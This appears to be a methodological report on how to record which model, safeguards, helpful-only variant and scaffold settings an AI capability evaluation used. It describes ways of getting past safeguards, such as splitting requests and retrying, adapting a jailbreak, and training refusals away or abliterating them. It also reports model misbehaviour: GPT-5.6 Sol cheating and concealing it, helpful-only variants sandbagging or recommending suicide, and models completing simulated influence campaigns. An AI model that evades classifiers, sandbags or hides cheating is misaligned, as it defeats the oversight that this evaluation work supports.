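Suppose that Model K's threshold T is 50 solved tasks out of a set of 100 dangerous ones, and that the released product has a classifier that blocks flagged requests. "Model K does not reach threshold T" can then mean that the weights lack the capability or that customers cannot obtain it. The evaluator can test with the classifier off or on, which gives four combinations:

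| Claim | Tested with safeguards off | Tested with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability | Direct evidence | A low score may be due to the safeguards |
| Customers can't obtain the capability | A low score supports the claim; a high score leaves it open | Direct evidence, but only for those safeguards and that much effort to evade them |

If the evaluator turns the classifier off and Model K solves 20 tasks, the result supports both claims, because a classifier that only blocks requests can't add an ability the weights lack. Routing requests to a fallback model could add one, because the fallback model could be better at the task. For example, Opus 4.8 scored 40% on the hard questions of a biology benchmark and the restricted Claude Mythos Preview scored 29.6%, although Mythos Preview was the stronger model overall. The evaluator should therefore test the fallback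 model as well.

If Model K solves 80 tasks with the classifier off, the weights have the capability. Customers may still be unable to use it, but only a test of the safeguards can show that.

Now suppose the evaluator tested only with the classifier on, and Model K again solved 20 tasks. The classifier may have blocked 75 of the 100 tasks, in which case the model solved 20 of the remaining 25, or 80%. If the blocked tasks were about as hard as the others, the model would have solved about 80 of the 100 with the classifier off. The attestation would then be accurate for the product as tested but would greatly understate what the weights can do.

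This error matters even to people who use only the protected product, because others may get the model without its safeguards, including the developer's staff, exempted partners and thieves. Anthropic thinks that a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights.

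The claim about customers should be tested with the classifier on, but the evaluator also has to attack the safeguards, because running the tasks as written shows only what a cooperative user can obtain. An attacker whose request is blocked will reword it, split it into harmless-looking parts or start again. Anthropic built an automated attacker that splits requests and starts again, with up to 400 turns per attempt. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks and Opus 4.8, with its default safeguards, to complete 57%.

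Having both results would help customers of Model K most. If the model scored 80 with safeguards off and skilled testers' attack failed with safeguards on, customers would learn that the model is dangerous and its safety depends on the classifier.

### Why "on" is too coarse

An attestation that says only "safeguards on" has the same weakness as one that says only "Model K", because the words can refer to many settings. A reader would need to know:

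- which safeguards were active, since a customer may have the cyber ones and not the biology ones;
- which version of each classifier and probe was running;
- the threshold at which each one acted;
- whether a flagged request led to a refusal, a weaker answer or another model, and which model;
- which product and access tier the evaluator used, and on what dates.

The threshold is easy to overlook because changing it requires no new classifier. A typical classifier gives each request a score and acts if the score is high enough. Imagine that Model K's classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests at a strict setting and 10% at a looser one that annoys fewer customers. If an attacker rewords a request ten times and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

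1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10 at the strict setting,

1 − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 at the looser one.

Real attempts are not independent, and monitoring may close the account before the tenth attempt. Still, a developer could move from the first figure towards the second by changing one number, without changing the weights or the classifier.

Fable 5 also shows how quickly versions change. Anthropic suspended access to both models in June. The US government lifted export controls on them on 30 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Fable returned with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that this classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable's programming scores in the June system card may therefore be too high for the redeployed version, even if the weights did not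 change. The US government's CAISI tested both the "prior" and "new" safeguards. Those labels were clear at the time but will become ambiguous at the next update, like "final checkpoint".

### What disclosure gives to attackers

Publishing all these details could help people who want to defeat the safeguards. An attacker who learns that a classifier covers one technique but not a closely related one knows which to try. Even a version label can help them. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside groups that tested the defences on Opus 4.8, had a jailbreak for an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. If the label had stayed the same, anyone with the old jailbreak could have guessed that it still worked.

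However, some items on the list are more sensitive than others. Customers already know which product and access tier they use, and Fable's users see a notice of which model answered. Attackers can learn from that notice whether each attempt triggered the classifier. A hidden safeguard would have kept this from them, but Anthropic gave up that advantage when it made the AI development safeguard visible. Exact thresholds and known gaps are more dangerous to publish, and most customers could do little with them.

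A developer can keep those details out of the public attestation by publishing a salted commitment to the full safeguard settings, then opening it for a regulator if a dispute arises. The developer can also show the settings to a government body from the start. The UK institute and CAISI have already tested Fable's safeguards directly, so this would extend an existing relationship.

Customers can't learn from either method whether the safeguards have changed since the test. To inform them, the developer could publish a dated notice whenever it changes a safeguard, naming the area and saying whether the new version is stricter or looser. Anthropic's statement about the new classifier came close to this. A notice of a looser safeguard would help attackers somewhat, so the developer might send it to the evaluator first and publish it after a new test.

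## Helpful-only variants as the tested model

A model may still refuse dangerous requests after the classifiers around it are turned off, which keeps evaluators from seeing what its weights can do. Most released models learn to refuse during post-training, and a developer can't switch that training off for one customer. To avoid the refusals, evaluators often test a helpful-only variant, which is a different model from the one the public gets.

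### How developers make one

A developer can make a helpful-only variant by saving a checkpoint before refusal training and continuing post-training from there without the examples that teach the model to refuse. This doesn't always produce a compliant model. One group of researchers gave several open base models no refusal training, only instruction training on harmless maths problems, and some of the resulting models still often refused harmful requests.

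The alternative is to take a model that already refuses and train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this to gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI was preparing to release. They trained it further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens answers that earn a reward, and rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%. People who modify open models also use abliteration, which takes less compute and edits the weights to remove the internal direction associated with refusing.

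All these methods produce different weights, so the variant has its own hash (or its adapter does, if the developer stores the extra training separately). Evaluators may also test other systems that are easy to confuse with a helpful-only variant:

| Tested system | How it differs from the released system | Same weights as the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Release with filters off | Only the configuration | Yes |
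| Pre-mitigation checkpoint | The developer saved it before some or all safety training | No |
| Helpful-only variant | Trained to comply, or never trained to refuse | No |
| Version fine-tuned for dangerous tasks | Extra training in a field such as biology or hacking | No |

Some older system cards use the label "pre-mitigation", which describes when the developer saved a checkpoint. The label "helpful-only" instead describes how a model should behave. A pre-mitigation checkpoint may still refuse some requests and may lack skills that the released model learned later. A helpful-only variant can come from the final checkpoint and have all those skills.

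Developers don't always use the term "helpful-only" precisely. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a helpful-only version that "does not include any safeguards", one "with harmlessness safeguards removed", and one "with reduced harmlessness training". These could be one model or several. If the harmlessness training was only reduced, the model may still refuse some of the tasks in a test.

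### Why evaluators test a model nobody will use

One of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues ran asks for long written answers about making biological weapons. Human experts scored roughly 20%. The released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure what it knew. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and added biology training, the model beat the experts.

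Anthropic reported a similar contrast in April 2026, when it tested whether models could run political influence operations on their own. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and training in place, but without them, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half.

The case for testing a helpful-only variant can be set out as an argument:

1. Refusals hide some of what the released model can do.
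2. The variant does not refuse.
3. In every other respect, the variant is as capable as the released model.
4. Therefore nobody misusing the released model can get more out of it than the evaluator got out of the variant.

Wallace and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 as an "upper-bound proxy" for what an attacker could achieve. The attacker might jailbreak the released o3 or split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, but would at best get the answers the helpful-only version gives freely.

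Refusals hide more of a model's capability in some tests than in others. Wallace and colleagues found that the released o3 refused only 0.7% of their cybersecurity tasks, so they tested that version directly. The original gpt-oss never refused those tasks, and it refused a substantial share of the tasks in only one of the main biology tests, since most of those tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. When a model rarely refuses a test's tasks, it is better to test the released version, because the result then requires no assumption about a second model.

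A helpful-only variant may also refuse more than its name suggests. Researchers who examined helpful-only versions of three Claude models found that the Sonnet 4.5 version often refused harmful prompts and the Opus 4.5 version sometimes did. Suppose a variant of Model K solves 45 of 100 dangerous tasks and refuses 10, and threshold T is 50. It solves half of the 90 tasks it attempts. At that rate, it would also have solved five of the 10 it refused and reached the threshold.

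Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot than a refusal. The same researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems, a goal, and information suggesting that doing well would interfere with that goal. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 gave deliberately poor answers much more often than the ordinary version, which often recognised the set-up as a test. Anthropic looked for this in its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage of the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it drew 1,000 transcripts from four checkpoints (two partly trained, the final one and a helpful-only one). Another Claude model graded them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort. For an attestation based on the helpful-only variant, the useful figure would be the rate for that checkpoint alone, because a pooled rate could hide a problem in one of the four.

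### Is the variant as capable as the release?

The assumption of equal capability can fail because training a model to comply can damage its other skills. Wallace and colleagues had to tune the training settings slightly to preserve gpt-oss's performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. A variant that branched off early may also have missed later improvements. For example, if the developer then spends a month teaching only the release to use tools, the release could become better than the variant at long tasks in a biology lab or on a computer network, and the variant's score would no longer be an upper bound.

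An attestation based on a helpful-only variant overstates the danger if the variant is more capable than the released model, which is inconvenient for the developer but safe for everyone else. If the variant is less capable, a finding that it fell below the threshold may be false for the released model.

An evaluator can check whether the helpful-only variant and the release differ in ability by running both on harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones, such as debugging ordinary laboratory protocols or repairing software. These tasks shouldn't trigger refusals in either model, so any difference in score should reflect ability, provided both get the same tools, time and number of attempts. As with two checkpoints, a finding that the variant scored below T also applies to the release if the variant's score would still be below T after adding the largest advantage the release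 could plausibly have, given the results on the harmless tasks.

Suppose the evaluator runs 400 harmless tasks. The release solves 28 that the variant fails, and the variant solves 20 that the release fails. The release is ahead by eight tasks, or 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.4 to 5.4. If the variant solved 40 of the 100 dangerous tasks, adding 5.4 puts Model K at 45.4, below the threshold of 50. If the variant solved 46, the same addition gives 51.4, so the evaluator could not rule out that the release reaches the threshold. The dangerous test also has sampling error, so a careful evaluator would want a wider margin.

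The comparison assumes that a gap on harmless tasks predicts the gap on dangerous ones. That seems reasonable for general skills, such as using tools or keeping track of a long plan. The comparison would miss a difference in dangerous knowledge, for example if the developer had used training to remove parts of virology from the release. But the release would then be weaker than the variant, so the upper bound would still hold.

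Published comparisons fall short of this. The GPQA check on gpt-oss is partial, because an exam doesn't test long tasks, and Wallace and colleagues report the result without the two scores. SecureBio's virology scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, which barely differed between variants, also measure knowledge rather than performance on long tasks. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) offers tools for comparing the two kinds of open-weight model. It focuses on the gap caused by the safeguards themselves, whereas the equality check requires measuring any gap that remains once refusals play no part.

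### Claude's simulated influence campaigns

Anthropic regularly uses helpful-only variants to test whether a model could run a covert influence campaign. The model works on simulated social media platforms, where it has to obtain phone numbers and email addresses, create accounts, post, and keep the campaign going for several simulated weeks despite bans and rate limits. In some runs, the operator changes the campaign's objective halfway through. The two scenarios involve discouraging a candidate's supporters from voting and inflaming divisions within a country.

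For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty and reported the median score at the hardest level, out of 32:

| Helpful-only variant of | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The fully trained versions of all four models refused to take part. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign. This conclusion is about the product, but the evidence came from the helpful-only variant, so it depends on the two being equally capable. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison of the two on harmless tasks alongside these scores.

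The card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, covers the same kind of test. In its executive summary, Anthropic ranks a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training" above Claude Opus 5 and a little below Claude Mythos 5.1. This makes clear that Anthropic did not test the released model, but the summary doesn't specify which checkpoint the variant came from or how much safety training remained. It also identifies the two comparison models only by product name. If Anthropic followed its July practice, their results came from helpful-only variants too, since the ordinary models would have refused.

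Anthropic's biology results for Opus 5 are harder to trace to one model. Anthropic ran the automated tests on several checkpoints and a helpful-only version, then reported the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate the most the model could do, and it errs on the side of caution because chance tends to raise the highest of several scores. However, the 0.59 on a virology exam and the 0.872 on a long virology task may have come from different weights. An attestation that gave one hash for all the results could therefore be wrong, so each score would need its own hash.

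### The "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, but its June statement doesn't explain what "railfree" means. OpenAI may have trained a separate model to comply, in which case the two versions have different hashes and a reader needs to know how they compare in ability. Or it may have removed filters around the same weights, in which case the versions share a hash and any trained refusals are still there.

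The statement also doesn't specify which version METR used to estimate the length of software task the model could complete. The choice of version may have had little effect on the model's ability to do ordinary programming tasks, which models rarely refuse, but it could have had a larger effect on how often the model cheated. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and this cheating made its estimates very uncertain. If the cheating rate came from a variant with altered training, it would be weak evidence of how often the released model cheats.

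METR said its testing focused on capability, not alignment, but it also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to cheat and conceal misbehavior. It based this on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI had shared. To apply these findings to the product, a reader would need to know which version of the model each observation or incident involved.

### Fine-tuning gpt-oss to be dangerous

The argument for helpful-only testing assumes that an attacker can only send requests to the released model. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one can also train it further. An attacker might therefore get more from the model than testers get from a helpful-only variant.

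Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much more dangerous an attacker could make the model through further training. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version for biology to comply with harmful requests, answer specialist questions, and use a web browser. They trained another for cybersecurity on 264 practice challenges in which the model breaks into a program to find a hidden string.

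The biology version improved substantially on many tests, mostly because it no longer refused and had learned to browse better. It fell short of experts at debugging laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by a single point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version scored 0% on simulated networks unless it received hints.

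OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach "High" capability in either field. For biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

OpenAI identified these test versions better than Anthropic and METR identified theirs. Wallace and colleagues named the parent, a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, and outlined the extra training. They also warned that the model card's numbers are not exactly comparable with theirs because the card used the release version. They gave no hash, and they did not publish the fine-tuned weights, which is understandable because those weights were trained to be dangerous. But an outside group with enough money could repeat the training on the public release and see whether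 it gets similar results.

Even these versions don't establish a firm upper bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out. The claim that gpt-oss did not reach "High" applies to the model after a particular amount and kind of extra training, so an attestation based on such a test should describe the attacker the evaluator assumed.

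### Why findings about behavior don't carry over

A refusal rate measured on a helpful-only variant doesn't apply to the released model, because the developer made the variant to refuse less. Findings about alignment (whether a model has harmful aims or deceives people) are also unreliable, because training a model to comply can change its character in unintended ways.

According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a helpful-only GPT-4o that OpenAI used for internal evaluations recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. OpenAI had not previously known about this behavior, which the paper attributes to the helpful-only training. An evaluator who reported such answers as a property of GPT-4o would have alarmed people about the wrong model.

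The researchers who studied helpful-only Claude models found milder problems of this kind. Sonnet 4's variant sometimes expressed a wish for fewer restrictions, supposedly so that it could help users better. The researchers also trained several models to comply with harmful requests and saw misalignment in those as well. Training on the same amount of harmless data did not produce the serious misalignment, so further training alone probably wasn't the cause. They could prevent many of the problems by also training the model to have a consistent character. Two helpful-only variants of the same release can therefore behave quite differently, depending on how the developer made them.

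A reassuring alignment result for a helpful-only variant can't be assumed to hold for the release either. A variant's capability can serve as an upper bound because removing refusals should only increase what a model will reveal. But the variant might be more or less deceptive than the release, so an honest variant doesn't show that the release is honest. METR avoided the issue in its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 by stating that it did not attempt to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties.

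### When only the variant was tested

If an evaluator tested only a helpful-only variant, "Model K does not reach threshold T" is an inference about Model K. The attestation should make that clear and give readers the facts on which the inference depends. For Model K it might read:

> A helpful-only variant of Model K did not reach threshold T. The developer says it trained the variant from the release checkpoint to comply with harmful requests. The variant refused none of the scored tasks. On 400 harmless tasks, the release scored 2 points higher than the variant (95% interval −1.4 to 5.4), and the conclusion holds even if the true gap is 5.4 points. The evaluator did not run the dangerous tasks on the release and draws no conclusion about the release's refusals or alignment.

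The evaluator can publish all of this while keeping the dangerous results secret, because scores on harmless tasks do not help an attacker. It should also give separate hashes, or salted commitments to them, for the variant and the release. If the evaluator could not run the release even on harmless tasks, it should say that the claim of equal capability comes from the developer.

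## Scaffolds, prompts and inference settings

Two evaluators can test the same weights behind the same safeguards and still report different scores. Each also chooses the program that runs the model, the instructions the model receives and the computation it may use. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) makes this explicit by writing a success rate as

A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B).

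M is the model and π is the protocol, such as whether the model gets one attempt or several. D is the range of tasks, I is the information the model sees, E is the environment it works in, H is the scaffold (often called a harness) and B is the budget. Each measured score estimates A for one combination of these seven variables, so an attestation that names only M leaves the other six unspecified.

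### Nine settings and how they act

| Setting | How it can change a result |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Its instructions can lead the model to refuse, answer briefly, check its work or submit early |
| Tools and network access | The model can run code or look things up, sometimes including the answers |
| Scaffold and its version | This program determines what the model sees at each step, how its commands run and when it has to stop |
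| Context length | The model can take in only so much text at once; after that, the scaffold has to end the run or shorten the history |
| Token budget | The run ends after a set amount of reading and writing (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes) |
| Reasoning effort | The model reasons for more or less time before it answers or acts |
| Parallel attempts | The system makes several tries and selects or combines them |
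| Sampling temperature | A higher value gives chance a larger part in the choice of each word |
| Number precision | Rounding can tip the choice between two almost equally likely words, and the rest of the answer may then diverge |

Network access can matter more than anything else on this list. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested models on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software projects. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Scores from those runs would have partly measured how well the models could find the answers online.

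### Changing only the scaffold

Liu and Han's main experiment ran seven models through three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated identical runs to see how much of any difference was due to chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

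The exceptions were large. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, apparently because it did not continue answers cut off at an output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. Adjusting scores by a fixed amount for each scaffold would therefore not work, because the right correction depends on the model.

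Researchers disagree about how much scaffolds matter. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice between leading models. Their examples include Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Six leading models tested with the standard scaffold all scored within 4.9 points of each other.

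By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes across 642 tasks, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for differences between tasks. Still, one of the three models scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the other two.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from chance. Liu and Han point out that most published comparisons ran each combination once, although ten runs of an unchanged set-up can differ by up to 6 points. The disagreement also varies with the type of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second figure is very uncertain.

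An attestation covers one model in one scaffold, so the average effect is of little use to its readers. They need to know which scaffold the evaluator used, because nobody can predict whether a particular pairing will be an exception.

### Budgets, effort and attempts

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) kept one scaffold and varied the token budget in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard original mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average across six models, though the gain varied widely. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. The comparison is uneven because the FrontierMath budget grew tenfold and the SWE-Bench Pro budget less than twofold. The FrontierMath result also rests on only 12 problems. Still, a reader who doesn't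 know the token budget can't tell whether a larger one would have changed the score much.

A full description of the budget also has to include whether the model received feedback on its answers. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it.

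A model's score also depends on how it uses its tokens. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared two ways of using a fixed budget with Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 5,000 tokens, a single agent that revised its work after feedback solved 93.3%, while taking the best of several separate attempts solved 77.8%. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent solved 57.8%, while taking the best of several attempts solved 80.0%.

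Reasoning effort has very different effects on different models. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), moving from low to high effort raised Gemini-3.1-Pro's score by 23.6 points, while GPT-5.4's scores at low, medium and high effort stayed within 3.7 points of each other. A label such as "high" has no fixed meaning across developers, or even versions of one model, so it identifies a setting only when the record also names the model version.

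### Chance and rounding

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make an agent test repeatable. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested agents at this setting on 15 simulated customer-service tasks. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an identical configuration moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks.

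Number precision is one cause of varying results. A computer rounds as it adds, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order depends on the type and number of processors and on how many requests they handle together. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 hardware and batch settings at a temperature of 0 with a fixed random seed. Accuracy still varied with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, especially on harder programming problems. It varied much less with 32-bit numbers.

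The developer of a hosted model controls these details, and an outside evaluator usually can't see them, which limits what a later check can prove. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) notes that consistency across number formats matters when an audit needs an exact replay. Its remedy reduces the differences but doesn't guarantee identical outputs. An evaluator who repeats a test should therefore compare scores, with their margins of error, and not expect the same text.

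### The o3 gap

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, The Decoder reported. The company released the model on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, published its own score of about 10% for the released model, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's test. Its methods page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, suggests three possible reasons for differences between the two organizations' results: OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal scaffold, more computation, or a different set of problems. The December version of the benchmark had 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

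A fourth possibility is that the released model differs from the one tested. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a version called o3-preview on its own benchmark of abstract puzzles. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, published on 22 April 2025, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was a different model. The released version could process images, had less computation available and had further training for chat and other products.

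OpenAI's staff gave explanations of both kinds. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, had said the December score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". It also reported that, after the release, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the production model was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed.

To divide the gap among these causes, let S(model, set-up, problems) be a score, where "set-up" covers the scaffold and the computation. Then

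S(Dec, OpenAI, 180) − S(Apr, Epoch, 290)

= [S(Dec, OpenAI, 180) − S(Dec, Epoch, 180)] (set-up)

+ [S(Dec, Epoch, 180) − S(Apr, Epoch, 180)] (model)

+ [S(Apr, Epoch, 180) − S(Apr, Epoch, 290)] (problems).

The total difference is about 15 points. The published explanations don't include the December model's score in Epoch AI's set-up or the released model's score on the 180 older problems, so the set-up could account for all 15 points or for very few.

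The choice of problems could explain at most about 6 of the 15 points, and the model and set-up would have to explain the other 9. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. If the 290 included all 180 older problems and every correct answer was to one of those, the released model would have scored 29 ÷ 180, or about 16%, on the older set, which is 6 points above its overall 10%.

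Two further facts make computation a plausible cause of the gap. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, according to BusinessGhana. If that score came from the same model and problems with less computation, the difference in computation could explain the whole gap. Epoch AI also raised its token limit tenfold to 1 million in November 2025, so its April test probably allowed o3 only about 100,000 tokens. The released model could still have been weaker than the one OpenAI tested in December.

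ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3-preview scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark at one level of computation and 87.5% with 172 times as much. The model and the questions were the same, so the extra computation probably accounts for most of the 12-point difference.

The released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize can't attribute the drop from the earlier version's score to one cause, because the model, its training data and the available computation had all changed. At medium effort, o3 returned no result on seven of the 100 tasks. These counted as wrong, so the score would have been 60% if o3 had answered all seven correctly.

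OpenAI may still have reported its score accurately. A record of the December checkpoint, scaffold, computation per problem, number of attempts and list of problems would have let Epoch AI test the released model under similar conditions, or at least compare results on the same problems. Readers had the same difficulty with OpenAI's revised Astra figures in 2026.

### gpt-5-thinking-pro: one set of weights, two systems

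OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses parallel computation. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two names refer to one set of weights, which has one hash.

Parallel attempts can greatly increase a model's success rate. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time would solve it at least once in eight independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94. A real product would gain less, because its attempts are not independent and it has to select one without access to the correct answer.

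OpenAI did not repeat its everyday safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, which runs gpt-5-thinking with parallel computation, because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results "strong proxies". It did test gpt-5-thinking-pro separately for biology, because parallel computation can raise scores and the model was already close to the "High" threshold. It then treated the model as High in both settings.

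This is a sensible way to decide which differences are material, since extra attempts seem more likely to change a score near a threshold than a refusal rate near 100%. However, only the biology results come from testing gpt-5-thinking-pro. Anyone attesting to its refusals would be relying on OpenAI's judgement that the setting made little difference, and should say so.

According to the card, OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests at the model's maximum verbosity, which was above the API's "high" option and so unavailable to customers. OpenAI warned that verbosity can affect results. If a customer repeated one of these tests through the API and got a different score, that alone would have been no reason to suspect different weights.

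### What a hash can pin

An evaluator can hash any part of the set-up that exists as a file:

- the scaffold's code, for which a Git commit hash is often enough;
- the system prompt, the task instructions and the descriptions of tools;
- the container image, a package that holds the operating system, programs and libraries the agent uses;
- the settings file, the test questions and the grading program.

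These hashes can be public even when the files are secret, with salted commitments for short files such as prompts.

Version names are less exact. Liu and Han describe one of their scaffolds as Claude Code 2.1, but for most models this covered releases from 2.1.259 to 2.1.273. They cite a finding that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day. The attestation also needs to identify the version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, so a score for "FrontierMath" could refer to substantially different questions.

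Even exact hashes can miss part of the configuration. OpenCode downloads a search program the first time it needs one, so a hash of OpenCode's code would not cover that program. None of Liu and Han's three scaffolds sends a temperature setting, so the model's provider chooses the temperature and could change it without altering any file the evaluator had hashed.

An agent's instructions may also differ from the limits the software enforces. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent's instructions gave a limit of 115,000 output tokens. When the software enforced that limit, the agent passed 1 of 8 attempts on two tasks. When the software allowed 230,000 tokens but the instructions stayed the same, it passed 4 of 4. Both groups of runs would have had the same prompt hash. Evaluators should therefore record the settings the software enforced during the run as well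 as the files they started from.

Files that work separately can also conflict when combined. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave the agent a different copy of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) than the grader used, which crashed the grader in 13 attempts. Hashing the complete environment after installing the scaffold is safer than listing the scaffold and container separately.

### Components that cannot be hashed

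An evaluator can't hash a live website, another company's service or a person. It can only record what each contributed to the test:

| Component | What to record |
|---|---|
| Live websites | Address and time of each visit, a saved copy of what the model received, and any sites the evaluator blocked |
| Search engines and data services | Provider, type of account, dates, every query and reply, prices and spending limits |
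| Hosted models, including those that grade answers or play the part of a user | Exact name, settings, dates, raw answers, errors, and how the evaluator scored failed requests |
| People | Number, relevant expertise, instructions, hours worked, the help they gave and the model each person used |

The evaluator can hash the saved pages and replies to prove later that nobody has altered the record, but the hash can't restore the website as it was. Replaying the saved pages to a newer model works only while that model requests pages the first one visited. If it searches for something else, the evaluator has to return an error or use the live web, and the two tests are no longer the same.

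Prices belong in the record because they can affect a score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested security agents that could pay for web searches through Brave Search and for internet records through WhoisXMLAPI. In one analysis, an attempt lost all its points if the model and these services together cost more than $0.80. If a provider had raised its prices, the same actions could have scored zero.

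Failed requests can also look like a model's mistakes. In July 2025, Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on 48 of Epoch AI's hardest problems. Network errors or timeouts affected eight of them, and Epoch AI generally counted those answers as wrong and reported a score of 2%. For an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, requests for 21 of 290 problems still failed after at least ten retries each, but these failures did not recur in a later rerun. Because Epoch AI published these counts, readers can work out how much higher the scores might have been.

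People are the hardest component to describe. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each person Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This result depends on the people as well as the model. A group with more experience of such programs might have shown a larger or smaller difference, so the evaluator should describe the participants' skills but need not name the participants.

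In one set of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five scenarios unaided, but occasionally solved two when it received a rough plan. An evaluator can save a plan written in advance as a file and hash it. If a person instead improvises advice during the run, the evaluator needs to record each message and when the model received it.

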